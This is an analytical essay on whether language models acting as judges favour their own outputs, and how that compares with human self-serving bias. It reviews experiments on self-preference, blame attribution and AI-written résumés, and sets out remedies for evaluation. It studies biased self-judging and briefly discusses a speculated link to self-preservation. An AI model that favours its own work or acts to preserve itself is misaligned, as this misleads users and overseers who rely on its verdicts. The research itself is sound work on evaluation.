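Relabeling someone's own work tests whether they judge it differently when they think it isn't theirs. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, had people solve logic problems and write an argument for each answer. They then evaluated answers and arguments that supposedly came from others. In one case, the researchers secretly presented a participant's own answer and argument as someone else's, and a different answer as the participant's own.

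In two experiments, 56% and 58% of the participants who didn't notice the switch rejected their own argument. Rejecting it often improved their answers. The share who were right on the switched problem rose from 41% to 62% in the first experiment and from 43% to 64% in the second. People seem to check an argument less carefully when they produce it than when they think it is someone else's.

The result is less general than it may seem, because the main analysis left out the roughly half of participants who noticed the switch. *Discover* magazine pointed out that those who noticed tended to have done well on the logic problems, so some of the others may not have been paying much attention. The switch also put another person's name on the participants' argument and made it contradict the answer they believed was theirs. They may have rejected it because they disagreed with it, not because of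 who seemed to have written it. A test that changed only the name would better separate these explanations.

At scientific conferences, researchers can compare authors' opinions of their papers with reviewers' decisions. In *How Do Authors' Perceptions of Their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions and Peer-Review Decisions?*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed authors who submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021, a large machine learning conference. The median author gave their paper a 70% chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted only about 25% of papers. At least half of the predictions were 70% or higher, so even if the rest were zero, the average would be at least 35%, which is still above the acceptance rate.

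Reviewers' mistakes don't excuse the authors' optimism, because the authors were predicting the decisions, not just rating their papers. But authors could be too optimistic without being swayed by a wish to succeed, because researchers tend to submit the work that looks best to them, which will include work they have overrated by accident. Even someone whose opinions were right on average would be too optimistic about the papers they chose to submit, unless they allowed for this selection.

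### Features to compare

A comparison with language models can look for these features of the human bias:

- People's judgments of the same evidence depend on which side they are on.
- The bias can persist in private, even when people earn money for being accurate.
- People underestimate how biased they are.
- Threats to a person's self-image make it stronger.
- It can benefit a client or an employer, even when the person gains nothing.
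- People need some evidence for the conclusion they favor, and considering the weaknesses of their own case can reduce the bias.

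## Whether the machine tendency is a self-serving bias

People judge evidence, credit and fairness in their own favor, and some language models rate their own text more highly than other judges do. The argument that these are the same kind of thing has five premises:

1. The judge's verdicts depart from a fair standard.
2. They depart from it in favor of the judge's own output.
3. They do so because the output is the judge's own.
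4. Favoring its own output serves an interest of the judge.
5. The judge isn't deliberately deceiving anyone, and the tendency persists when someone asks it to be fair.

Researchers can count verdicts to check whether a model favors its own text when judging, but the count alone can't show why it does, or whether the model has any interest that the bias could serve.

### Whether verdicts lean toward the judge's own text

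Judging error explains most of the harmful self-preference that early studies measured, but some judges keep a surplus after researchers subtract it. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found a lean in more recent models too. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked in the course of their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without names. The researchers calculated

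bias = average place from the other seven judges − place from the judge that wrote the answer.

First place is best, so a positive score means that a judge favored its own answer. All eight judges had positive scores, with an average of 1.22 places.

Inaccurate judging can produce a positive bias score without any favoritism. A judge that ranked answers at random would rank its own 4.5 on average. If the other judges ranked that answer 7, the formula would give a bias of 2.5 places. This could explain the small positive scores of the two Qwen models, whose answers usually came last.

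Random ranking can't explain the scores of the stronger models. The paper's win rates imply that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them 4.7. If Sol had ranked answers at random, its score would have been near zero. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answer first, and the other judges ranked it 2.0 on average, so its score of 0.97 was close to the highest it could get.

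These scores show disagreement with other models, which is not necessarily error. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review, and Sol's answers may be better than the other judges rated them. The evidence of error is stronger for questions with an answer key, where three large models backed their own wrong answers more often than other models' answers that reached the same wrong conclusion. The first two premises are therefore true of some judges on some tasks, but not of language models in general.

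### Four hard cases

A judge can favor something that happens to be its own without favoring it for that reason.

An examiner might make a mistake when working out the answers to an exam, then repeat it in marking. The examiner would pass their own script, but also that of any student who made the same mistake. Roytburg and colleagues make a similar comparison with a student taking a multiple-choice test. A student who can't work out the answer unaided may also have trouble picking it from a list, and may guess or rely on superficial cues. Most of the harmful self-preference in earlier studies fits this pattern.

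Lehr and colleagues raise the possibility that models in earlier studies of writing favored their own outputs because they liked the style. A model may consider a certain style good and reproduce it. Similarly, a painter who admires the style he paints in will probably prefer his own pictures to his rivals', but he would like a good imitation by someone else just as much.

Taste of this kind could produce the results on medical questions. Suppose one model prefers and writes short answers, while another prefers and writes detailed ones. Each ranks its own answer first and the other's second, so each gets a bias score of 2 − 1 = 1 place, although neither considered who wrote what. Ansari and colleagues favor an explanation like this. When they named the writers on 200 of the questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. If the judges had favored answers for being their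 own but were unsure which those were, the names should have increased the bias. The test isn't decisive, because a judge must also know which name is its own, and GPT-4o often did not when researchers used it without a system prompt.

A painter might work in a style because he admires it, or he might have come to admire it because it was his. It is hard to establish which came first in a language model, because the same parameters produce its writing and its judgments, and training changes both. Researchers could compare saved versions of a model from different stages of training to see whether its preferences as a judge changed before its writing did.

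The third case is a judge that reads a rival's text labeled as its own. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, the label "your own selection" raised scores about as much for other models' selections as for the judge's own. If "self" means only the model that produced the text, raising a rival's score isn't self-preference. But the result is still the best evidence that a claim of ownership can change a verdict, since the text stayed the same.

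Finally, suppose that two identical copies of a model each write an answer in a separate conversation, then compare the two answers. Most experiments on self-preference already involve copies in a sense, because the judge starts a new conversation with no memory of having written anything. A person who favored an identical twin's essay would be showing family loyalty, or perhaps a shared taste. For a model, it isn't obvious whether "self" should mean the parameters that the copies share or the single conversation. The copies' choices would help to show which of these matters:

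| What the model favors | First copy's choice | Second copy's choice |
|---|---|---|
| A certain style or content | The answer that has more of it | The same answer |
| Any text by this model | No reason to prefer either | No reason to prefer either |
| What it wrote in this conversation | Its own answer | Its own answer |

If each copy chose its own answer, it might only be staying consistent with its earlier reply. Researchers could check this by swapping the earlier replies, so that each copy's conversation presented the other copy's answer as its own. A copy that then defended the swapped answer would be responding to the text in its conversation, since it had not written that answer.

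### Three readings of "self"

Panickssery and colleagues use "self" in a plain sense, which is sensible for measuring the problem. If a judge ranks its own answers too high on a leaderboard, the ranking is equally wrong whatever the cause. The plain sense also lets researchers test self-recognition, because they can score how well a model picks out its own text without deciding whether it has a self-concept.

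On this reading, the examiner and the painter both show self-preference. The term describes whose text gained but not why, so it can't by itself support a comparison with people's motives. Panickssery and colleagues treated the cause as a separate question. They thought settling it would require studying models' internal mechanisms with tools that did not yet exist.

Lehr and colleagues make a stronger claim, that models show "self-love", by which they mean only a link between "me" and "good", not feelings or free will. Their best evidence is that a model's preference followed the identity it was assigned.

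They also measured how fully a model accepted its assigned identity, by having it pair the two models' names with words such as "me" and "they". The table shows how often each model matched its real name with the "me" words and with the good words after the researchers gave it a false identity:

| Model and assigned identity | Real name matched with "me" words | Real name matched with good words |
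|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, told it was Gemini | 6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o, told it was Claude | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, told it was Claude | 4% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, told it was ChatGPT | 44% | 56% |

The preference reversed where the model accepted the false identity, and was close to even where the model only partly accepted it. Four rows are few, but this is the pattern to expect if identity drives the preference. However, these experiments concern names, companies and products, so they don't show that a judge reading unlabeled text connects any of it with itself.

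Roytburg and colleagues warn against describing judges in human terms such as "narcissism". Their strongest point is that when a test without the judge's own answer gives nearly the same result, self-preference explains little of that result. Such terms can also lead to the wrong remedy. Someone who thinks a judge is vain may hide which model wrote each answer, when the problem is that the judge can't do the mathematics. The paper's measure doesn't identify the mechanism, so even a judge that favors its own answers more than the comparison test can explain may not do so out of vanity.

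The human comparison still has some value despite their warning, because about half of their judge-task combinations kept a significant surplus. Psychologists also used the term "self-serving bias" for decades while disagreeing about whether the bias was motivated.

The three positions conflict less than their wording suggests. A model can link "me" with "good" when a prompt gives it an identity, yet judge unlabeled text by its own preferences and mistaken beliefs. Chae and colleagues' results fit this account, since the judges' self-preference was close to zero on average without labels and clear with them. There is currently good evidence that a judge favors a text because it is its own when the prompt identifies the text as the judge's own, but only weak evidence when it doesn't.

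### Asking a judge to be fair

A model acting as judge would be deceiving its users if it concluded that the other answer was better but reported that its own was. Favoritism in its verdicts isn't evidence of deception, since an honest mistake could produce the same verdicts.

Models' explanations of their answers can leave out a likely influence, as people's do. In a sample answer from Lehr and colleagues, GPT-4o assigned every good word to GPT and every bad word to Gemini. Its explanation cited tone, connotation and "general perceived brand persona", but didn't mention that GPT-4o was one of the two models. This omission resembles people's failure to notice their own bias, but a model's explanation may have little to do with how it reached its answer.

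Telling a model to be fair doesn't remove the tendency. An instruction to be neutral weakened GPT-4o's preference for its own name but didn't eliminate it. The models that judged medical answers still favored their own, even though Ansari and colleagues had told them to use only the question and the answers, and not to guess which model had written each answer.

The fifth premise is mostly true, but it gives the analogy little support. The examiner satisfies it too, because a reminder to be fair doesn't correct a mistaken belief. Persistence would be better evidence of self-serving bias if researchers could show that the judge knew enough to get the answer right. They could first test whether a judge reliably rejects a wrong answer when another model gives it, then test whether it accepts the same answer when told that the answer is its own.

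### Whether a model has an interest to serve

A bias seems to be self-serving only if something matters to whoever has it. For people, that might be money, reputation or a good opinion of themselves. A scale that reads too low favors the customer, but the scale gains nothing from this.

Lehr and colleagues list several reasons to doubt that language models have anything comparable to human self-regard. It probably evolved because it helped people survive, and models haven't faced similar competition for survival. Models also have no childhood in which to compare themselves with others, and no body to protect. Developers train them to be polite, which one might expect to make them modest.

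One reply is that training could give a model an interest in a functional sense, without any feelings. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped animals with hearts survive. Similarly, a tendency could serve a model's functional interest if the model has that tendency because it earned reward in training. Reinforcement learning scores a model's answers and changes the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. If a model voted on which answer should win and earned reward whenever its own answer won, training could strengthen a tendency to vote for itself because that tendency earned reward.

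This shows how a model could acquire such an interest, but not that today's judges have one. A judge normally receives nothing when its own answer wins, and reward is a signal that changes the model during training, not something the finished model collects. If training rewarded a certain style and the model then favors that style when judging, the favoritism is a side effect of rewarding the style.

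The experiments with false identities are weaker evidence against a functional interest. GPT-4o gained nothing by favoring Gemini, but an unusual prompt could misdirect a useful tendency. In the same way, a newly hatched gosling may follow a person instead of its mother, even though following has a function.

A strict version of the premise would also exclude some human cases, such as the flat-fee advisers who leaned toward their clients. The bias need only come from a motive that usually serves the person. People show such motives independently of the bias, because they pursue money and status in many other ways. A comparable test for a model would be whether it protected its own standing by different means in different situations and gave up something else to do so, which a preference for a certain style wouldn't explain.

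The bias might instead serve the developer, which gains when a judge ranks its models highly. An auditor's bias can also serve a client, but the auditor depends on the client for fees. A model that describes its developer leniently may treat the company's success as a goal or only repeat its publicity.

Lehr and colleagues see a possible connection with self-preservation. Some theorists expect advanced AI systems to protect themselves because they can't achieve their goals if someone switches them off. Lehr and colleagues suggest a more direct route, in which a model that already links itself with "good" starts its tasks with a bias toward its own operation. They call this an open question. Their experiments measured word choices and ratings, and the closest they came to testing this was having models rate software built on themselves or on a rival. The claim that favoritism serves the judge's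 interests is the least supported part of the analogy.

### Credit for success and excuses for failure

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including self-serving bias in this narrow sense. They told a model that it had succeeded or failed at a management task and asked it to rate, from 1 to 7, how far internal factors explained its performance. The score is the rating after success minus the rating after failure, divided by the larger of the two. A model that answered 5 after success and 2 after failure would score (5 − 2) / 5 = 0.6. GPT-4o scored 0.59.

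This looks like the human pattern, but the test never asked about anyone else. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) reports that language models also tend to explain other people's successes by effort or ability and their failures by outside causes. A model that explains everyone's results this way isn't favoring itself. To isolate the self-serving part, a researcher would need

(internal rating after success − internal rating after failure, for itself) − (the same difference, for someone else).

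If the ratings are 5 and 2 for the model itself and 5 and 2.5 for another person, the differences are 3 and 2.5 points, so the result is 0.5 points rather than the 3 points from the first comparison alone.

GPT-4o scored much lower on other tests by Malberg and colleagues that compared the model with someone else. In one, the model read evidence that a past decision had been a mistake and said how likely it was to reverse that decision. GPT-4o scored 0.12 for sticking more firmly to a decision described as its own than to someone else's. In another test, it scored 0.14 for expecting better luck for itself than for another person. The tests use different questions, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but GPT-4o's large score came from the test that didn't compare the model with anyone else.

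Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, changed a model's role while keeping the evidence the same. GPT-5.1 wrote 200 records of failed tasks whose cause was deliberately unclear. In half, an AI agent had worked for a human user, and in the other half one agent had planned the work and another had carried it out. Six models read each record twice, once as the agent reflecting on its own failure and once as an outside observer. Each time they had to blame either the agent or an outside cause. The table, calculated from the paper's results, shows how often four of them blamed an outside cause:

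| Model | Working for a user: as agent | As observer | Working with another agent: as agent | As observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 1% | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 6% | 57% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15% | 4% | 61% | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45% | 20% | 65% | 39% |

All six models blamed outside causes more often when they played the agent. This resembles the effect of assigned sides in the lawsuit experiments. But in cases involving a user, GPT-5.1 blamed the agent 94% of the time whichever role it played, which is the opposite of making excuses. It may have learned to defer to users.

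The models had not done the work they were asked to explain, so these results show the effect of an assigned role. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used tasks where the cause of failure was known, but the prompts described one role as defensive and the other as critical. A model that made excuses in the defensive role may only have been following instructions. GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Zhipu, changed its explanation with its role on 52.7% of the financial questions, and fewer than half of those changes were self-excusing.

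An agent may also look self-serving because of what it can see. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain with six agents and introduced a defect at one step. When a separate company ran each step, agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly located 63.8% of the defects that began at other companies, but only 18.5% of those that began at their own. An agent at the step where a defect enters sees it in the incoming material, so it has reason to blame an earlier step.

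Arslan checked this by having one company run the whole chain, so that no agent had another company to blame. Accuracy still varied with position in much the same way. At three positions, it was 97.7%, 5.4% and 16.4% with one company, and 97.6%, 1.6% and 17.3% with three companies. Arslan therefore rejected the idea that the agents were protecting their own companies.

The closest comparison with people is *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* by Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026). They paired up 800 agents based on Llama-3.3-70B to play a game that 764 people had played earlier. Each player chose one of nine places to look for food, and places with more food had a higher risk of predator attack. The pair went to the midpoint of their two choices and shared the result. Each player then said how much of the credit or blame was their own.

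On average, people claimed 8.1 percentage points more of the credit for successes than of the blame for failures. The agents claimed 3.1 points more. The details differ too. When two partners made different choices, their shares should add up to 100%:

| Players | Credit claimed by the safer and riskier partner | Total credit | Blame accepted by the safer and riskier partner | Total blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
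| People | 46.9% and 65.6% | 112.5% | 30.0% and 61.9% | 91.9% |
| Agents | 43.4% and 65.6% | 109.0% | 43.0% and 56.8% | 99.8% |

The totals are approximate because they combine averages over many players. They suggest that people and agents both took too much credit, but that people took too little blame while the agents accepted nearly all of it. The agents' pattern is close to the one Miller and Ross saw in the early evidence on people.

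Okada and colleagues also estimated how much weight each player gave to the partner's preferences when choosing a place. People who gave those preferences more weight showed less bias in sharing credit and blame. Among the agents, this relation disappeared after the researchers accounted for how far apart the partners' choices were. The agents' answers about responsibility therefore seem to have had little to do with a general tendency to put themselves first. The study tested only one model, with assigned attitudes to risk, and the agents split responsibility equally in 74% of rounds.

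Models can reproduce parts of the human self-serving bias, especially when a prompt assigns them a side. But none of these experiments shows a model making excuses for its own real failures that it would not make for someone else's.

### Motive or information processing

The dispute over whether human self-serving bias comes from motives or from ordinary reasoning also applies to language models. A model might favor its own outputs because of mistaken beliefs, familiarity or taste, in which case the favoritism would be a by-product of how the model processes text. If it came from identity, loyalty or functional interests, it would be more like a motivated bias.

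The comparison depends partly on what causes self-serving bias in people, which is disputed. If it comes mostly from ordinary reasoning, a model could share it without having any interests, and the fourth premise would be unnecessary. If it requires a wish, models that favor their own text through taste or error have a different bias.

Tetlock and Levi's doubt that experiments could settle the matter applies less to language models, because researchers have more control over a model than over a person. Researchers can start from identical copies, choose exactly what each copy reads and, with open models, determine what it learned beforehand.

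Researchers can already assign identities to models at random, which Lehr and colleagues point out would be neither ethical nor practical with people. They could also separate the effect of owning a work from the effect of knowing more about it. A human author always remembers more about writing a paper than a reader does, but researchers could give two copies of a model the same draft and working notes, then tell one copy that it wrote them and the other that a different model did. Any difference in their verdicts would come from the claim of ownership.

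Another test is to raise the stakes, because threats to self-image increase the bias in people. Suppose the label "your own" adds 0.4 points to a rating when nothing depends on the rating, and 0.9 points when the prompt says that the developer will withdraw the lower-rated model. A self-serving motive would explain the extra 0.5 points, but a preference for certain phrases would not. The judge might still be playing the part of a threatened machine, so it would help to compare this result with one from a prompt in which the judge plays a fictional character facing the same threat.

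Researchers could also deliberately train a functional interest into a model. They could reward one copy for correct verdicts and another for choosing its own answer, then test both on unfamiliar tasks. The second copy would show what a bias looks like when it exists because it was rewarded. If ordinary judge models behaved like that copy, for example by favoring any text they were told was theirs, whatever its style, the case for a motive would be stronger.

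To test whether the link between "me" and "good" comes from human writing, researchers could train small models from scratch on text without passages where people praise themselves or excuse their failures. If the link disappeared, models trained on unfiltered text would have learned it from people's descriptions of themselves, and it would not be evidence that those models had interests of their own.

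## Consequences for evaluation by AI, and ways to reduce the error

A ranking is wrong by the same amount whether the judge favors its own answers because they are its own, because it prefers their style, or because it misjudges their quality. But the cause matters for fixing the ranking, because a remedy for one cause can leave the others in place.

### When self-preference changes a decision

Self-preference distorts a comparison only if the judge favors one side more than the other. If a company uses GPT to choose between two prompts for GPT, both sets of answers are GPT's own, and most of the favoritism should cancel out. Uneven favoritism can reverse a decision when it is larger than the true difference in quality.

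Suppose a leaderboard ranks four models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of a fixed reference model. Models A and B are equally good, and A is also the judge. The surplus is the number of points that self-preference adds to A's win rate:

| Model | Fair win rate | With a surplus of 5 points | With a surplus of 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| D | 54% | 54% | 54% |
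| A (the judge) | 50% | 55% | 65% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The smaller surplus moves A from a tie for third place to second, and the larger one moves it to first, ahead of a model whose fair win rate is 8 points higher.

The distortion is greater when the models compete directly, because each point A gains is a point its opponent loses. A surplus of 15 points turns an even match between A and B into 65% against 35%. If all four models play one another, A's average rises by 15 points, and B's falls by 5 because B loses 15 points in one of its three matches. A therefore gains 20 points on B.

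A surplus that appears only when the judge's own answer is worse has a smaller effect on the overall win rate. If the judge's answer is worse on one question in ten, a 20-point surplus on those questions adds 2 points to the overall rate.

Some real judges have surpluses as large as those in the example. To turn the scores of Yang and colleagues into win rates, let ρ be how often a judge chose its own answer over an equally rated one in both orders, and C its rate of consistent choices. If a verdict that changes with the order counts as half a win, then

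win rate = ρ + (1 − C) / 2 = 0.5 + (ρ − C / 2).

The term in the last brackets is the published score. If a judge is as consistent about its own answers as about other models', adding the score to 50% gives its win rate against equally rated answers. That rate would be 65% for Google's Gemma-3-27B, 53.5% for xAI's Grok-4-Fast, and only 27% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These scores may reflect a preference for certain features instead of favoritism, but the effect on the ranking is the same.

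Adding test questions does not help. It reduces random error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, but self-preference pushes every verdict in the same direction. For two equally good models competing directly, the judge's measured win rate would usually fall in these ranges (95% intervals):

| Number of questions | Surplus of 5 points | Surplus of 15 points |
|---|---|---|
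| 100 | 45% to 65% | 56% to 74% |
| 1,000 | 52% to 58% | 62% to 68% |
| 10,000 | 54% to 56% | 64% to 66% |

Suppose a model judges its own answers against those of an equally good model. Its correct win rate is 50%, but its bias toward its own answers raises the measured rate to 55%. With 100 questions, the confidence interval still includes 50%, so a careful reader would call the match undecided. With 10,000 questions, the same reader would be almost certain, wrongly, that the judge is the better model.

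### Leaderboards, hiring and measures of progress

The top models on leaderboards often have such close scores that a small bias can change their order, as it could have in the data that Spiliopoulou and colleagues analyzed.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, argue that benchmarks scored by model judges can produce high-confidence rankings that are largely noise. One of their tests measures how much of a judge's overall verdict follows from its scores on the criteria it was given. If a judge rates two answers equally on accuracy, depth and clarity but still strongly prefers one, the verdict depended on something outside its instructions. That could be self-preference, but the test can't show whether it is.

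Job applicants use language models to write their résumés, and employers use them to screen applications. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that models preferred résumés they had written to those written by people or other models, even after accounting for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. If an applicant with a human-written résumé had a 20% chance of being shortlisted, an equally qualified applicant who used the employer's model would have a chance of about 25% to 32%.

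The bias was stronger against résumés written by people than against those written by other models, so part of it may be a general preference for machine writing. In *AI–AI Bias* (*PNAS*, 2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues had models choose between products, scientific papers and films based on descriptions written by people or by language models. The models tended to choose the items with AI-written descriptions, and did so more often than human raters did. A business that wrote its own descriptions could therefore lose sales to one that used a model, even if the customer's shopping assistant and the competitor's writing assistant came from different companies.

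An AI company that used its own models to rate how much they contribute to its research would face a similar question. The models might rate themselves too generously or too harshly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's low score for its own answers shows that the direction isn't obvious. A bias that stayed constant would distort the estimate for any one month more than the change between months. If people or another company's model also rated a sample of the same work, the company could see whether the choice of rater matters.

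### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause of the error | What reduces it | What leaves it in place |
|---|---|---|
| The judge can't tell which answer is right | Checkable answers, a more capable judge, written reasoning, human checks | Hiding who wrote the answers |
| The judge likes a familiar style | A judge with different habits, removing formatting, separate verdicts on each criterion | Hiding names, repeating the same judge |
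| The judge is related to one of the models | A judge or panel from unrelated families | A larger judge from the same family |
| The prompt says who wrote each answer | Hiding names | More judges who see the same names |

Statistical correction can address several of these causes, but only if someone has measured the bias first.

### Using a different judge

A judge that wrote none of the answers can still favor those of a related model or, as the results of Li and colleagues suggest, a model trained on its output. An evaluator should therefore check the company name, the judge's base model and, where the developer discloses it, the source of the training data.

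A replacement judge also has to be competent. Chen and colleagues recommend first testing a possible judge on the task itself, because models that solved more problems were usually better judges. For systems that cover many subjects, they suggest sending each question to the model that is strongest in that subject.

General ability is a less reliable guide. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, by AICET, a research group at the National University of Singapore, compared 14 models' Elo ratings (scores based on head-to-head comparisons) with how well they rejected invalid feedback. A high rating did not predict good performance. Rejecting a single bad text requires a judge to notice an error without seeing a better alternative, whereas Chen and colleagues tested whether judges could choose the right answer from a pair.

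### Using several judges

A panel of judges can reduce random error and the influence of any one judge. If A is one of five judges and the other four are unbiased, averaging all five scores cuts A's 15-point surplus to 3 points. Leaving A out when the panel scores A's answers removes the surplus, but different panels then score different models, so the scores need adjusting for how strict each judge is.

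The benefit depends on the judges' making different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104,

or about 10% of the time. But if two of them share a base model and always agree, those two decide every vote, and the panel is wrong 20% of the time. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. Correlation alone isn't proof of a shared bias, since accurate judges also agree with one another, so it helps to check whether they agree when they are wrong.

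Even unrelated judges can share a fault. All 14 models that AICET tested approved invalid feedback too often, though they recognized valid feedback more than 96% of the time. A majority vote preserves a mistake that most of the judges make. AICET also tried a "minority veto", in which objections from a few judges are enough to reject a text.

Running the same judge several times addresses a different problem, false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, reduced them in judges that look for unsafe or unhelpful messages. The company began to flag a message only if every run of the judge failed it. It also softened the scoring instructions and chose a suitable model for each of its 21 evaluators. Confirmed false alarms fell by 99%, and the share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% to 49%. The evaluators still caught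 every message in a test set of the worst failures.

MagicSchool made three changes, so the 99% can't be credited to repetition alone. Repetition works best on errors that vary between runs. If a judge wrongly fails a message 10% of the time, three independent runs will all fail it only 0.1% of the time. Running the judge again doesn't help if it fails that message every time or always prefers its own answer.

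### Hiding names and removing style

Hiding authors' names is easy and prevents the effect of labels that Chae and colleagues measured. Names can also appear in filenames or in an answer's opening, where the model introduces itself. However, most experiments on self-preference already hid the authors, so the surpluses they found occur even without names.

Hiding style is harder. *Judging the Judges*, by Soumik, compared nine ways of reducing bias in five judges and found much more style bias (0.10 to 0.76, depending on the judge) than position bias (at most 0.04). Most of the style bias favored Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, over plain prose. A judge that favors this formatting and also uses it will appear to favor its own outputs.

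Converting every answer to plain text would remove that advantage, but it could also make some answers worse, since a table can make a comparison easier to follow. Rewording goes further, but the experiments with synonyms and paraphrases showed that it can also make a judge less likely to choose its own correct answers or increase its preference for wrong ones.

The remedies that Soumik tested also helped some judges more than others. One strategy raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the reference verdicts by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5, but the gains for Gemini Pro and GPT-4o were small and not statistically significant. With a low-cost combination of methods, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0% agreement, the highest in the study, at about a tenth of a cent per evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% with the same combination, at about 15 times the cost. An evaluator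 may therefore gain more from applying such methods to a cheap judge than from paying for an expensive one.

### Checking answers and asking people

When a program can check an answer, using it instead of a judge removes both judging error and self-preference, at least for the part of the task it covers. Chen and colleagues point out that many open-ended tasks have such parts. A persuasive essay, for example, contains factual claims that someone can verify separately from its style. The judge's preferences can still affect the score for the rest.

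People can check the parts that programs can't, but at a much higher cost. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 for two models to rate 2,000 answers. They estimated that having three people rate each answer, at 2 to 3 minutes per rating and $25 an hour, would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. At that rate, 100 answers would cost $250 to $375.

A small sample of human verdicts can reveal a large bias. Suppose judge A prefers its own answers to B's 65% of the time, while people would prefer them 50% of the time. Human verdicts on about 90 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If A preferred its own answers 55% of the time, the same chance would require about 800 pairs.

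Chen and colleagues suggest directing human reviewers to the kinds of questions the judge itself often answers incorrectly, since harmful self-preference can occur only when the judge's own answer is worse. Reviewers then find more errors per hour, but errors also look more common than they are, so estimating the overall bias requires a random sample as well.

### Correcting the scores

An evaluator can subtract a bias once human ratings have shown how large it is. Spiliopoulou and colleagues fitted a formula with one term for a judge's bias toward its own answers and another for its bias toward answers from its model family. Suppose a judge gives its own answers an average of 0.93 and a rival's 0.92, and the fitted bias toward its own is 0.02. Subtracting that bias lowers the judge's own average to 0.91, which puts the rival ahead. The researchers used more than 5,000 answers with expert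 human ratings, so developing this correction takes a lot of work.

A similar method works for judges that pass or fail a text. Suppose a judge passes 96% of valid texts and 60% of invalid ones. If half the texts are valid, it will pass 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 78% of them. Someone who knows the two error rates can work backward to the true share:

(0.78 − 0.60) / (0.96 − 0.60) = 0.50.

AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a more elaborate version, which estimates each judge's error rates from a few sets of human-labeled data. With five sets, the method's largest error was 1.2%, about half that of the best panel of 14 models.

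Self-preference can make this correction inaccurate if the evaluator uses the same error rates for every author. Suppose the judge above passes 75% of its own invalid texts instead of 60%. If half of its own texts are valid, it will pass 85.5% of its texts overall, and the formula will give an estimate of (0.855 − 0.60) / 0.36, or 71% valid. To get the right answer, the evaluator has to measure error rates separately for the texts the judge wrote, and preferably for texts by related models too.

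### Reasoning before the verdict

Chen and colleagues found that judges preferred their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned in writing before choosing, rather than answering immediately. Models trained to reason at length usually did better than that. On the MATH500 problems, Qwen2.5-32B preferred its own wrong answers 71.0% of the time without reasoning and 56.2% with it. A version trained for long reasoning did so 34.6% of the time.

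Roytburg and colleagues tested whether reasoning also reduces the surplus that remains after subtracting the judge-error baseline. The table shows results from both studies:

| Judge and task | Own wrong answer preferred, without reasoning | With reasoning | Surplus in points, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 56.9% | 19.3% | 9.4 | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MATH500 | 71.0% | 56.2% | 12.4 | 8.3 |
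| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH500 | 34.3% | 21.2% | −3.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 63.6% | 40.4% | 10.3 | −4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MMLU | 76.0% | 57.1% | 17.1 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 73.4% | 68.5% | 23.3 | 9.7 |

Roytburg and colleagues call the benefit of reasoning inconsistent. That description fits their mathematics results, where the surplus fell for only two of five judges, but the surplus also fell for four of five on programming and all five on MMLU. These comparisons are rough because the number of examples with and without reasoning differs greatly. Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics result, for instance, comes from 29 examples without reasoning and 148 with it.

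A judge's surplus can grow even as its judgments improve. In the data from Roytburg and colleagues, reasoning lowered the probability that Qwen2.5-7B gave to other models' wrong mathematics answers from 40.3% to 27.7%, but the probability it gave to its own wrong answers fell only from 49.7% to 46.6%, so the gap widened from 9.4 to 18.9 percentage points. Reasoning is therefore a good way to reduce judging errors, but it may not fix whatever makes a judge treat its own mistakes differently.

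### Separate verdicts on each criterion

Yang and colleagues tried replacing the single overall verdict with five narrower ones. The judge picks the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and whichever answer wins at least three is the overall winner. The idea is that an attractive style might win on clarity but shouldn't decide which answer is more accurate.

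The method reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four judges chosen for their strong bias toward their own answers. Most of that reduction came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose score fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09. The other three averaged a reduction of roughly 10% to 19%, depending on how the researchers computed the overall figure. The judges remained about as good at picking clearly better answers. Asking them to explain their reasoning first, by contrast, sometimes raised their self-preference slightly.

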